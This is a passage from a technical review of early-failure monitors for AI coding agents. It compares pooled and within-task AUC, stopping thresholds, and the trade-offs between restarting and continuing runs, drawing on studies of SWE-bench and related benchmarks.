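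Stopping at the first red would wrongly end 65% of successful runs within ten steps, while the test wrongly ends at most 5%, however many steps there are. In a successful run, *M* behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair games. If the gambler quits on reaching $20, the expected final amount cannot exceed $1, so the chance of reaching $20 is at most one in twenty.

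The protection makes the monitor slower. In this example, the logarithm of *M* rises by an average of 0.15 per step in a failing run and has to reach 3.0, so an alarm takes at least 19 steps on average. By then, it may be too late to restart the run successfully.

The true probabilities are unknown in practice, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate *M* from past runs by training a simple classifier for each step. Because these estimates contain errors, the researchers replace the threshold of 20 with one based on a second set of successful runs. They take the highest *M* from each of those runs and choose a threshold from these maximums, with a margin for sampling error. With their settings, a 5% limit requires at least 116 successful runs in the second set. With fewer, the method never stops a run.

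E-valuator was tested on mathematics problems and factual questions, using scores from AI judges and other models that rate each step. On the question set HotpotQA, the limit was set at wrongly stopping 40% of successful runs. Stopping on the raw scores caught 84% of failing runs but also stopped 60% of successful ones. E-valuator caught 78% of failing runs and stopped 31% of successful ones. A safe threshold for the raw scores, without accumulating the evidence, caught only 36% of failing runs.

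Limiting false aborts does not guarantee a worthwhile reduction in token use. On the mathematics dataset MATH, E-valuator used 84% of the tokens and kept 86% of the correct answers, so the number of tokens per correct answer hardly changed. The limit on false aborts is an average over all runs that would have succeeded, so a monitor can meet it and still stop most of those runs on hard tasks.

### When savings outweigh lost successes

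Wang and colleagues' figures for Qwen3.6-27B show how the right threshold depends on the value of a solution. The agent made 500 runs, of which 333 would have succeeded without the monitor. Assume that an average run costs $1, that savings in tokens are savings in money, and that the owner gives up on any run the monitor stops. The last three columns show the savings minus the value of the lost solutions.

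| False-abort target | Successes lost | Saved | Net, solution worth $2 | Net, worth $5 | Net, worth $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 | $102 | $70 | $22 | −$58 |
| 10% | 33 | $140 | $74 | −$25 | −$190 |
| 15% | 49 | $188 | $90 | −$57 | −$302 |
| 20% | 65 | $225 | $95 | −$100 | −$425 |
| 25% | 80 | $245 | $85 | −$155 | −$555 |

At the 5% target, the monitor saves $102 and loses 16 solutions, so it pays for itself only if a solution is worth less than about $6.40. With length alone, the limit is about $3.60. If a solution is worth $2, the best target is 20%, because moving to 25% saves another $20 but loses 15 more solutions, together worth $30.

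Without a monitor, a solution costs $1.50 on average, so the agent isn't worth running if a solution is worth less than that. At the 5% target, stopping runs and giving up makes sense only in the narrow range where a solution is worth between $1.50 and $6.40. A working bug fix is often worth far more than six runs of an agent. For such tasks, a monitor like this is useful only if the owner spends the savings on another attempt, as in the RestartSmart method (see "Restarting compared with continuing, and what to keep").

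If a wrongly stopped run is restarted, the mistake leads to another attempt rather than the loss of a whole solution. Agent A's runs that are unfinished at 20k tokens need another 40k to reach the 60k mark, and a solution takes 80k on average. Restarting the runs that a monitor flags therefore helps only if fewer than half of them would have succeeded. If the monitor catches half of the doomed runs and wrongly stops 10% of the good ones, the average number of tokens per solution falls from 80k to 74k. If it wrongly stops 25% of the good ones, the average stays at 80k.

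## Whether a signal reads the run or only the task

Most of the tests in the previous section mix runs from many tasks. Some tasks are much harder than others, so a monitor can score well by recognizing hard tasks, even if it detects nothing about how the current run is going. A hard task lowers both the continuation value and the restart value, so its difficulty may be a reason to give up but not to restart.

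### What AUC measures

The usual score for a failure monitor is its AUC (area under the curve). Among all pairs of one failed run and one successful run, the AUC is the fraction in which the failed run has the higher failure score, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Pooled AUC* uses all pairs, including those whose runs come from different tasks, while *within-task AUC* uses only pairs of runs of the same task.

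*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a signal based on the run can differ from one based only on the task. An agent attempted two issues from Django, a web framework, ten times each. It solved django-10914 nine times and django-10973 once. Suppose a predictor uses no information from the runs and scores each one by its issue's failure rate, which is 0.1 for django-10914 and 0.9 for django-10973. Pairing each of the ten failed runs with each of the ten successful ones gives 100 pairs.

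| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10973 | 10914 | 81 | 81 |
| 10914 | 10914 | 9 | 4.5 (all ties) |
| 10973 | 10973 | 9 | 4.5 (all ties) |
| 10914 | 10973 | 1 | 0 |

The pooled AUC is 0.90, and the within-task AUC is exactly 0.50. If an operator restarted a run of django-10973 because of its high score, they would replace a run that had a 10% chance of success with one that had at most the same chance and a smaller budget.

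### Why ordinary benchmarks hide the difference

Pooled AUC is a weighted average. Let *w* be the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same task. Adding up the points separately for same-task and cross-task pairs gives

pooled AUC = *w* × within-task AUC + (1 − *w*) × cross-task AUC.

In the Django example, *w* is 18/100 and the cross-task AUC is 81/82, so the pooled AUC is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

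If task *u* has P*ᵤ* failed and N*ᵤ* successful runs, then

*w* = (sum of P*ᵤ* × N*ᵤ*) / (sum of P*ᵤ* × sum of N*ᵤ*).

Suppose there are *K* tasks, each with *P* failures and *N* successes. Of the *KP* × *KN* pairs of a failure and a success, *K* × *P* × *N* come from the same task, so *w* is 1/*K*. With 500 tasks, that is 0.2%. Tasks that the agent always solves or never solves have no same-task pairs, which makes *w* even smaller. In one collection with ten runs on each of 500 tasks, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a share of 0.07%.

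Many benchmarks record only one run per task, which makes *w* zero. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, points out that a pooled AUC from such data, however high, cannot by itself show that a predictor detects anything specific to the attempt.

A monitor that can read a run should also do better on cross-task pairs, so its pooled AUC would rise too. The small weight of same-task pairs only means that you can't tell from the pooled AUC whether the monitor's skill comes from reading the run or only the task.

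### Predicting failure without looking at the run

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used public collections of runs in which the same model attempted the same task several times. Their within-task AUC compares only runs by the same model, even when a collection includes several models. The last column gives the share of model–task pairs with both a success and a failure. Only these pairs count toward within-task AUC.

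| Collection | Models | Runs | Tasks | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Three Llama 3 models | 80,036 | 3,591 | 22% |
| SWE-rebench, run in OpenHands | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 67,074 | 6,306 | 28% |
| LiveClawBench (assistant work) | 17 models | 6,834 | 134 | 22% |
| SWE-bench repeats | Laguna-XS.2 | 5,000 | 500 | 41% |
| SWE-bench repeats | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 5,000 | 500 | 35% |

Published monitors often report a pooled AUC between 0.85 and 0.94. The failure rate of a task's other runs alone gave an AUC of 0.945 on the SWE-agent collection and 0.974 on the OpenHands collection. A new task has no other runs, and predictions from the issue text and repository name reached only 0.598 and 0.616.

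On LiveClawBench, the benchmark's own labels for difficulty and subject reached a pooled AUC of 0.826, while predictors that read the start of the run reached 0.732 to 0.752. By this measure, the labels would be the better monitor, although they are identical for every run of a task. The failure rate of a task's other runs gave 0.894, and adding everything that happened in the current run raised this only to 0.923.

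### Close to chance in the early turns

To find out what can be learned from the runs themselves, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained predictors on features such as message lengths, error messages, repetition, the variety of tools and the words in the transcript. They tested each predictor on tasks that were not in its training data. The table shows the results on the SWE-agent collection.

| Turns seen | Pooled AUC | Within-task AUC |
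|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| None, failure rate only | 0.95 | 0.50 |

On the OpenHands collection, the within-task AUC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from turn 2 to turn 20, while the pooled AUC was 0.66 to 0.67. The pooled AUC is higher than the 0.616 from the issue text and repository, so watching the run apparently helped to show how hard the task was. That may be useful when deciding whether to give up.

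Monitors from other research groups did no better early on. Automata, which describes a run as transitions between a few states, had a published pooled AUC of 0.80 on complete SWE-agent runs. A reconstruction reproduced that figure, but its within-task AUC after one turn was 0.51. EarlyEval, a released system for predicting results early, reached a pooled AUC of up to 0.72 on the OpenHands collection before the agent had done anything. Its within-task AUC at that point was 0.50, since all runs of a task still looked the same. Over the first five steps, its 14 variants had within-task AUCs between 0.45 and 0.52. At the end of the run, these were still below 0.58, while the pooled AUC reached 0.77.

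The study also tested probes on the activations of the two models in the SWE-bench repeats. The researchers fed each model the exact tokens of its recorded runs and read its activations at four depths after turns 1, 3, 5 and 10. The average within-task AUC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. The probes could recover run length and repository almost perfectly, and they detected the outcome every time the researchers planted it in the data as a check. The Laguna test was large enough to rule out a within-task AUC above about 0.55, but not a smaller effect.

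These results cast some doubt on the early success of the probes in *Doomed from the Start*, which may partly have detected hard recipes in TextCraft. But the newer study can't settle this, because coding is too different from crafting games played by small models.

### Later turns and weaker agents

The signal gets stronger as runs go on. Part of the rise in the table could have come from short runs dropping out, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues followed a fixed group of 63,657 SWE-agent runs that lasted at least ten turns. The within-task AUC still rose, from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. A predictor trained directly to rank runs of the same task did slightly better at the start, with an AUC of 0.53 after one turn and 0.55 after five.

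Weaker agents also fail in more recognizable ways. After ten turns of SWE-agent, the within-task AUC was 0.64 for the smallest Llama model (8 billion parameters) and 0.57 for the largest (405 billion). Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, it fell from 0.83 for the weakest to 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. The figures for single models are very rough, because the collection has only about 60 same-task pairs per model, but the correlation of −0.66 between AUC and capability is unlikely to be chance. If this trend holds for newer agents, monitors that work on today's cheaper models may fail on better ones.

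A low within-task AUC doesn't have to mean that the monitor is bad, because the outcome may still be open. Suppose that after five turns half of a task's runs have a continuation value of *q* and the other half 1 − *q*. Even a monitor that knew these values exactly would have an AUC of *q*:

*q* × *q* + ½ × 2*q*(1 − *q*) = *q*.

The first term covers pairs in which the success came from the better half and the failure from the worse half, and the second covers ties. If the chances are 60% and 40%, no monitor can exceed 0.60. In Shen and colleagues' reruns, the largest drop in the chance of success typically came more than a quarter of the way through, which suggests that many runs still have much of their chance at this stage.

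### Spending the budget on other tasks

Knowing which tasks are hard can still save a lot of tokens when there is a list of tasks to choose from. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded runs. The aim was to solve as many different tasks as possible within a token budget. Each time a strategy picked a task, they drew one of that task's recorded runs at random, subtracted the run's tokens from the budget and noted whether it had succeeded.

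Their main strategy, budgeted Thompson sampling, keeps a range of plausible success rates for every unsolved task. Before each run, it draws a rate at random from each task's range, divides it by that task's average cost, and chooses the task with the highest result. Another model's record can provide the starting range. On the SWE-bench repeats, a task the other model solved *s* times in *n* attempts starts with an average rate of (1 + *s*)/(2 + *n*), so nine successes in ten attempts give 0.83 and one gives 0.17. Each failure then lowers the task's range, so the strategy gradually moves on to other tasks.

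The table shows how many of the 500 tasks each strategy solved with 2 million tokens and the Qwen model.

| Strategy | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Take the tasks in turn | 53 |
| Thompson sampling, starting from Laguna's record | 162 |
| Fixed ranking by Laguna's success rate per token | 167 |
| Ranking by Qwen's true success rate per token | 173 |

The borrowed record was useful because the two models' success rates on individual tasks were strongly correlated, at 0.86. On the OpenHands collection, starting from the record of the Llama models was worse than starting with no information, at 46.1 tasks against 52.5. All the strategies except taking tasks in turn also had the advantage of using each task's average cost from the complete records, which would not be available for a new list.

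On 250 tasks with Laguna, the researchers used Automata to stop runs after five turns, with thresholds tuned on the other 250 tasks. Depending on the budget, aborting alone solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than Thompson sampling, and it was no better than taking the tasks in turn. Combining the monitor with Thompson sampling solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks than Thompson sampling alone, a difference within the range of chance.

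This comparison suits someone with a long list of tasks of equal value who can leave the hard ones undone. Someone who needs one particular bug fixed cannot switch to an easier one, so for them the replay shows only that the monitor was too weak.

### How accurate a monitor has to be

The researchers then replaced the real monitor with simulated ones and set their within-task AUC at turn 5. On the Laguna tasks, adding a monitor to Thompson sampling helped once its AUC reached about 0.93 with a budget of 5 million tokens, or about 0.84 with 10 million. If the monitor made more of its mistakes on hard tasks, it needed an AUC of 0.90 to 1.00 to help. The real early monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55.

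On the OpenHands collection, even a perfect monitor made no difference with budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens and helped only at 25 million. A likely reason is that a small budget goes mostly to tasks the agent can solve. If nine in ten of the chosen runs succeed, a monitor can save tokens only by stopping the tenth early.

The gap between 0.55 and 0.84 is larger than it may look. The next table assumes that the monitor's scores follow bell curves of equal width for failed and successful runs, and that the threshold stops 5% of the successful ones.

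| Within-task AUC | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% |
| 0.55 | 7% |
| 0.65 | 14% |
| 0.84 | 41% |
| 0.93 | 67% |

At an AUC of 0.55, the monitor stops failing runs of a task only slightly more often than successful ones. By the calculation above, an AUC of 0.84 at turn 5 would require something like half of the runs having an 84% chance of success and the other half a 16% chance. For most agents and tasks, outcomes are probably not that predictable by turn 5, so better monitors alone are unlikely to raise the AUC to 0.84.

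The exact thresholds are specific to these collections and budgets. The calculation differs for someone restarting a single task, and a monitor has more evidence later in the run.

### The case for monitors

FailFast, the small trained monitor from the previous section, avoids two of these problems because it learns partly from pairs of runs of the same task and waits 20 steps before raising an alarm. It also uses more than the issue text. Without that text, it still caught 48.5% of failing runs at a 15% false-abort target, slightly more than when the recent steps were removed instead. But recent steps also show which files and tests a task involves. Wang and colleagues report no within-task AUC, so nobody knows how much of FailFast's performance comes from information about the run rather than the task.

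Training on same-task pairs alone is not enough. A similar monitor that Srinivasan and colleagues trained this way scored 0.50 within task at 20,000 tokens, and a simpler model based on action counts scored 0.54 at 40,000 and 0.56 at 60,000. Their monitor lacked FailFast's information about test progress. Their main collection is the set of OpenHands runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also used, so the two near-chance results on those runs are not independent.

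*Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that unfinished runs contain a usable signal. In the paper, a model writes scoring criteria for each task, drawing on lessons from related tasks, and judges several unfinished attempts side by side. When it judged them every 20 turns, the attempts it chose solved 64.8% of SWE-bench Verified with Nemotron 3 Ultra. Choosing at random from eight attempts solved 58.6%, and always choosing a successful attempt where one existed would have solved 76.2%. The model chose only between attempts at the same task, so recognizing hard tasks could not have produced the gain. However, the method repeatedly extends the most promising attempts, so some of its judgments come late, and a monitor of a single run has no other attempts for comparison.

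Finished runs are easier to tell apart. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to choose among eight finished attempts at an issue. Where the choice could matter, the model did 15.9 percentage points better than choosing at random. A signal that becomes clear only near the end comes too late for a restart under a tight cap, but it can help decide which patch to submit.

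A late or purely task-level signal can also save tokens when the operator gives up on flagged runs. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested small monitors on two closed models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The main monitor uses only the step number and the last three steps, and its AUC for Luna at step 5 was about 0.64. Each agent attempted each task once, so this AUC only compares runs on different tasks. The monitor still lowered Luna's cost per solution by 4.5% on SWE-bench Verified while keeping 99% of the successes. On a subset of the harder SWE-bench Pro, it lowered the cost by 24% but stopped 40 of the 144 runs that would have succeeded.

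The collections of repeated runs come mostly from open-weight models, several of them far weaker than current agents, so evidence from closed models matters here. StopLoss and FailFast show that monitoring can save tokens on closed models too, but neither shows that it can tell bad runs from good runs of the same task.

### Checks before using a stopping signal

Anyone who plans to restart runs based on a signal should first measure its within-task AUC, which requires running the same tasks repeatedly. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give a formula for how far the AUC of random guessing can differ from 0.5 by chance. If each of *K* tasks has five successes and five failures, that AUC will be within about 0.38/√*K* of 0.5 in 95% of tests. With 50 such tasks, or 500 runs, the range is ±0.05, so a measured AUC of 0.55 could still be luck. Only tasks with both successes and failures count, and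 these were a fifth to two fifths of the tasks in the collections above, so the test has to start with several times as many tasks as it needs.

The measurement should use only what is known during the run. Testing a signal "a quarter of the way through" depends on the run's final length, which nobody knows at the time. Automata scored 0.63 at the quarter mark, but only 0.57 at a fixed turn with a similar amount of history. The final length alone scored 0.61.

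A monitor should also beat rules that ignore the content of the run, such as the step count or a prediction from the issue text. These rules need separate tests for each kind of work. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports results for an agent that dealt with simulated customers of an airline and a shop. Transcript length had an AUC of 0.74 for the airline, where failing runs were longer, and 0.46 for the shop, where they were slightly shorter. Small changes in the setting can also matter. When a different model played the customer, the AUC of a monitor based on the text of the run dropped from 0.81 to 0.55.

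The threshold needs to be tested again on the tasks where the monitor will run. Liang and colleagues set their threshold for Luna to stop at most 5% of successful runs on a separate set of issues. It stopped 1% of successful runs on SWE-bench Verified and 28% on SWE-bench Pro, although the AUC was nearly the same on both.

If the aim is only to save money, the saving has to cover the monitor and the lost solutions. Suppose stopping avoids a share *g* of the agent's cost, the monitor adds a share *m*, and the operator loses a share *r* of the solutions. The cost per solution changes by a factor of

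(1 − *g* + *m*) / (1 − *r*),

so it falls only if *g* is greater than *m* + *r*. Claude Opus 5 had the highest AUC of all the monitors that Liang and colleagues tested. On Sonnet's SWE-bench Verified runs it avoided 16% of the agent's cost, but its own checks added 45% and it stopped 4% of the successful runs, so each solution cost 35% more.

The last check is to compare restarting runs based on the signal with three alternatives that use the same total budget: letting every run continue, restarting the same share of runs at random, and, if there is a list of tasks, moving the budget to the easier ones. The comparison with random restarts shows whether the signal adds anything, and the comparison with letting every run continue shows whether restarting was worthwhile.

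## Restarting compared with continuing, and what to keep

A signal that cannot distinguish good runs from bad ones gives no reason to restart. How much is lost by restarting anyway depends on how much budget is left and what the new run keeps from the old one.

### A replay of 147,002 coding runs

Srinivasan and colleagues compared three policies in October 2026: restarting the runs that a signal marks as weak, restarting the same number at random, and letting every run continue. They used 147,002 recorded runs on real software issues, covering four combinations of model and agent program.

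The decision came at 20,000 tokens, when nearly all runs were still going. A simple statistical model scored each run from features of the issue text, such as its length, and counts of what the agent had done so far. Among runs of the same task, such scores had an AUC of about 0.50, or chance, in all four settings. In the largest setting, this held for both easy and hard tasks.

The replay worked as follows:

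- Take a recorded run up to 20k tokens.
- If the policy stops it, replace it with another recorded run of the same task, chosen at random.
- Count the replacement as a success only if it solved the task within the tokens left under the cap.

With a cap of 75k and 20k already spent, the replacement has 55k left. A replacement that solves the task in 50k succeeds, for a total of 70k, but one that needs 60k runs out of budget and fails.

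The table shows the share of runs that succeeded under this cap, with the last column estimated from the other figures. Restarting a random half of the runs lowers success by half the gap between continuing and starting fresh, so doubling that loss gives the full gap.

| Setting | All continue | Lowest-scoring half restart | Random half restart | Fresh run with 55k (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
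| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 46.2% | 41.5% | 42.0% | 38% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1% | 35.8% | 36.4% | 32% |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 28.7% | 20.7% | 18.7% | 9% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 27.2% | 20.2% | 19.4% | 12% |

Restarting didn't save tokens either. In the SWE-agent setting, a run used 68.1k tokens on average when every run continued and 69.9k when the lowest-scoring half restarted. Each success took 237k tokens with continuing and 338k with restarting.

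Srinivasan and colleagues repeated the replay with seven thresholds and with caps of 30k, 50k, 75k and 100k. With the two kinds of restart and four settings, this makes 224 configurations. In 216 of them, continuing succeeded more often and used fewer tokens on average. Seven of the other eight were exact ties at the 30k cap. In the eighth, restarting raised the success rate by less than 0.01 percentage points and used 376 more tokens per run.

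### Why the second run does worse

One cause is the shorter budget after a restart. In the SWE-agent setting, 29% of runs with 75k tokens succeeded, but a fresh run with 55k would have had only about a 9% chance. To justify a restart, a monitor would have to find runs whose chance of success if continued had already fallen below 9%. With caps of 30k and 50k, at least 91% of runs needed more tokens than a replacement would have had.

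The other cause is repeated exploration, since the new agent has to find and read the relevant code again. If the signal doesn't distinguish between runs of the same task, a stopped run had on average the same chance of success as its replacement. Even without a cap, restarting then adds roughly 20k tokens per stopped run and doesn't change the success rate.

The token caps were tight for these agents. On tasks that both agent programs attempted with Qwen3.5, SWE-agent solved 47.3% without a cap but only 28.7% within 75k tokens. Restarting at 20k also gives up more than a quarter of a 75k budget. An earlier restart would leave more of the budget, but the scores were no better at 5k, the earliest point tested in the largest setting.

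The agent program also made a large difference. On those shared tasks, OpenHands solved 33.2% without a cap, 14 points less than SWE-agent. But under the 75k cap, the two programs' overall rates were within two points because so many SWE-agent runs exceeded the cap. The better program for a second attempt therefore depends on how much budget is left.

### How a signal at chance can beat random restarts

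In the two Qwen3.5 settings, restarting the lowest-scoring runs gave solve rates 1.98 and 0.77 points higher than restarting runs at random. This gain seems surprising because the signal's within-task AUC is 0.50, which is no better than chance. Srinivasan and colleagues explain the gain by separating it into two parts.

For each run, let *v* be the gain from restarting it: the replacement's chance of success, minus 1 if the original run would have succeeded within the cap. Let *D* be how much more likely the signal is to stop that run than a random choice would be. The signal's advantage over random restarts is the average of *D* × *v* over all runs. Within one task, where the averages are *D̄* and *v̄*,

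average of *D* × *v* = *D̄* × *v̄* + average of (*D* − *D̄*)(*v* − *v̄*).

The first term measures the effect of restarting more often on some tasks than on others. The second measures the effect of picking out the worse runs of a task. In the SWE-agent setting, the first term accounted for 1.75 of the 1.98 points. The second did not exceed 0.24 points in any setting.

Suppose a run of an easy task has a 90% chance of success if it continues and 60% if it restarts. For a hard task, the chances are 10% and 5%. A signal that measures only difficulty would restart every run of the hard task and none of the easy one.

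| Policy | Easy task | Hard task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All continue | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Restart the hard task's runs | 90% | 5% | 47.5% |
| Restart a random half | 75% | 7.5% | 41% |

Restarting runs based on the signal does six points better than restarting them at random, because it interrupts runs where a restart loses little. Letting every run continue would do better still.

The signal can also do worse than random restarts. Suppose a restart lowers the easy task's chance of success only from 90% to 85%, because its runs are short, but lowers the hard task's chance from 30% to 10%. The signal then averages 50%, and random restarts average 54%. With Qwen3-Coder and MiniMax, the signal did slightly worse than random restarts, again mostly because of which tasks it chose.

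### Equal tokens on mathematics problems

Bulut studied the related question of how much a half-finished piece of reasoning helps two small models solve mathematics problems. The usual method cuts the text at several points and lets the model continue from each one with a fixed allowance. If the success rate jumps between two points, the model seems to have had a breakthrough there.

But the success rate of continuations can jump simply because the remaining work starts to fit within the token limit. Suppose a solution always takes 3,000 tokens and each continuation gets 1,024. Continuations from token 500 always fail because 2,500 tokens of work remain, and those from token 2,100 always succeed because only 900 remain, even if the model made steady progress throughout.

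Bulut's restart control tests for this by also running the model from scratch with 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. The value of the first *t* tokens is then

(success rate when continuing from *t* with 1,024 more) − (success rate of a fresh run with *t* + 1,024).

In the example, a fresh run with 3,124 tokens also succeeds, so the difference is zero. Bulut applied the test to 89 problems with each of two models, making 178 cases. Only one case had earlier reasoning with a large value that a fresh run of up to 4,096 tokens could not match.

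A closer comparison used 13 cases in which the model usually succeeded when it continued from the last cut. For nine of them, Bulut had measured fresh runs at budgets that covered the same total number of tokens, and continuing did better in all nine, by a median of 31 percentage points. The other four needed fresh runs of 9,216 tokens, which Bulut had not made. Compared with fresh runs of 8,192 tokens instead, continuing did better in two cases and tied in two.

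With a larger budget of 8,192 tokens, fresh runs reached a 75% success rate in 11 of the 13 cases and matched the success rate of continued runs in 9. Keeping the old reasoning therefore mostly saved tokens, and seldom led to solutions that a fresh run couldn't reach.

The nine wins overstate the case for continuing in general, because Bulut selected these cases for their high success when continued. They provide little evidence about a run that is going badly. However, the test also favored restarting, because the fresh run received *t* + 1,024 tokens, while someone deciding at *t* with a total budget of that size would have only 1,024 left.

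Fresh runs at several token budgets can also show whether more tokens would help. Among problems that weren't solved almost immediately, the share solved from scratch rose from 0% with 1,024 tokens to 79% with 8,192 for Ministral-3, but stayed at 10% to 12% for Gemma-4. More tokens would fix many of Ministral's failures, but neither a longer run nor a restart would help much with Gemma's.

### Offering the old edits without the old reasoning

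A restart need not discard everything. RestartSmart, the second half of the system by Wang and colleagues, takes over when the FailFast monitor stops a run. It gives the new run the old run's code changes but none of its text:

- After the alarm, the old run continues to its next edit, and then until five steps pass without another. If there is no later edit, RestartSmart uses the last one before the alarm.
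- RestartSmart saves the changes to existing files and leaves out any files the agent created.
- The new run starts with the original code and a full budget. It has a command that can display the old changes, apply them or remove them again.
- A note warns the agent that the changes may be right, incomplete or wrong, and tells it to reproduce the bug before applying them.

Wang and colleagues had first considered passing a written summary to the new run, but found that summaries tied it to the old run's mistaken ideas. Summaries can also be inaccurate. *CompAct-Bench* (2026), which tested replacing an agent's history with a shorter version, found that the shorter version can distort the state of the task as well as omit parts of it.

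The table compares RestartSmart with a cold restart after the same alarms. Each result covers 500 runs on 100 tasks. Extra tokens are counted relative to running every agent once without a monitor.

| Model | False-abort target | No restarts | Cold restart | Extra tokens | RestartSmart | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10% | 48.2% | 50.8% | 12.1% | 52.2% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25% | 48.2% | 49.8% | 12.1% | 52.0% | 39.2% |
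| Qwen3.6-27B | 10% | 66.6% | 67.2% | 17.8% | 69.8% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 25% | 66.6% | 66.8% | 18.2% | 71.8% | 43.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 10% | 62.2% | 64.0% | 7.2% | 65.2% | 20.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 25% | 62.2% | 63.6% | 9.8% | 65.2% | 36.9% |

RestartSmart's gains over no restarts were statistically significant for all three models. Its gains over a cold restart were significant for Qwen3.6-27B and for the three models together, but not for either of the other two models alone.

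For Qwen3.6-27B at the 25% target, the monitor stopped 194 runs, of which 114 would have failed and 80 would have succeeded.

| | Failures turned into successes | Successes lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold restart | 23 of 114 | 22 of 80 | 1 |
| RestartSmart | 33 of 114 | 7 of 80 | 26 |

More than half of RestartSmart's advantage comes from recovering from the monitor's false alarms, when it stops a run that was about to succeed. That run may already have written the right fix, and the new run can use it.

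These figures also show how accurate a monitor has to be. If restarts rescue a share *r* of the failing runs and lose a share *l* of the good ones, they raise the number of successes only when the share of stopped runs that would have failed is above

*l* / (*l* + *r*).

For cold restarts this is 0.275 / (0.275 + 0.202), or 58%, which is almost exactly what the monitor achieved. For RestartSmart it is 23%. The calculation assumes that *r* and *l* stay the same when the monitor changes, which is only roughly true.

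Each extra success takes far more tokens than a success without restarts. At the 25% target, RestartSmart solved 26 more tasks but used as many additional tokens as 219 ordinary runs, or about 8.4 runs per extra task. Without restarts, a solution takes 1.5 runs on average.

Part of the gain may also come from letting the old run continue after the alarm. When Wang and colleagues cut runs off immediately, RestartSmart lost 18.8% of the wrongly stopped runs, up from 8.8%. RestartSmart also used considerably more tokens than cold restarts did, and using those tokens for additional cold runs might have narrowed the gap.

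### The argument for clearing the context

RestartSmart withholds the old transcript because it might mislead the new run. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, turns this concern into a mathematical model. An attempt consists of *T* steps, all of which must succeed. In a clean context each step fails with probability ε₀. If the transcript of a failed attempt is still in the context, each step fails with a higher probability ε₁. The chances that an attempt succeeds are then

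- *p*₀ = (1 − ε₀)^*T* in a clean context,
- *p*₁ = (1 − ε₁)^*T* after a failure.

If the agent clears its context before every retry, all *K* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*₀)^*K*. If it never does, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*₀) × (1 − *p*₁)^(*K*−1). Since *p*₁ is smaller than *p*₀, the second probability is larger whenever there are at least two attempts, so clearing the context is always better in that case. The printed proof reverses one of the inequalities, but the theorem is correct.

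The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that old context makes the next attempt worse (ε₁ > ε₀). If old context made the next attempt better, the same steps would prove that clearing it is always worse.

Yang supports the assumption with results from Verdent, a company whose agent solved 76.1% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt and 81.2% within three. Three independent attempts, each with a 76.1% chance of success, would have solved 98.6%. Yang treats the three attempts as sharing a context and finds that the model fits if *p*₁ is 11.3%. But Yang adjusted one free parameter to match one result, so a close fit was almost guaranteed.

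Differences between tasks could explain the result equally well. Suppose the agent can never solve 18.8% of the tasks and solves each of the others 93.7% of the time. Then it solves 76.1% of all tasks in one attempt and 81.2% within three, even if every attempt starts with a clean context.

In Yang's other data, two agents that retried in a fresh context also did far worse than the formula for independent attempts predicts. One solved 49.5% within five attempts, compared with a predicted 86.7%. Yang attributes their shortfall to task difficulty, which could also explain Verdent's.

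### Whether old context does harm

A fair test compares retries of the same failures with and without the old context. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 181 failed attempts by GPT-5.4 mini to fix bugs in Python projects. Every retry started from the original files and could take at most eight steps.

| What the retry received | Bugs fixed |
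|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% |
| A list of failing tests, error messages and changed files | 35% |
| A lesson written by the model | 37% |
| A shortened transcript | 39% |
| The lesson and the list | 40% |

None of these differences from a plain retry was statistically significant, so old context may have helped or made no difference. The results don't support the assumption that it does harm. Telling the agent only that an earlier attempt had failed produced no significant change. In a follow-up with 156 of the failures, giving the agent the transcript fixed 12 points more than this notice did, which was a statistically significant difference. A larger model showed no significant effect.

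The lesson did no better than the transcript it summarized and required an extra model call. Some of the gains may also be less useful than they look, because the agent's successful fixes broke other tests in the project more often when it had seen the earlier test results.

Studies of single failed steps show why both keeping a failed step in the transcript and clearing it can cause problems. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested very small models that call tools, such as a contact lookup. Leaving a failed call in the transcript raised the probability of repeating it from 0.06 to 0.54 when the model had four calls to choose from. Most of the effect came from the models' tendency to copy the wording of the failed call.

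In a test of one model with 0.5 billion parameters, deleting the failed step raised the share of failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier failure from 31% to 80%. The model always chose the most likely next token, so an identical context produced an identical mistake. An agent that samples its text would vary more. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong reduced the share to 16%, but did not raise the number of tasks solved.

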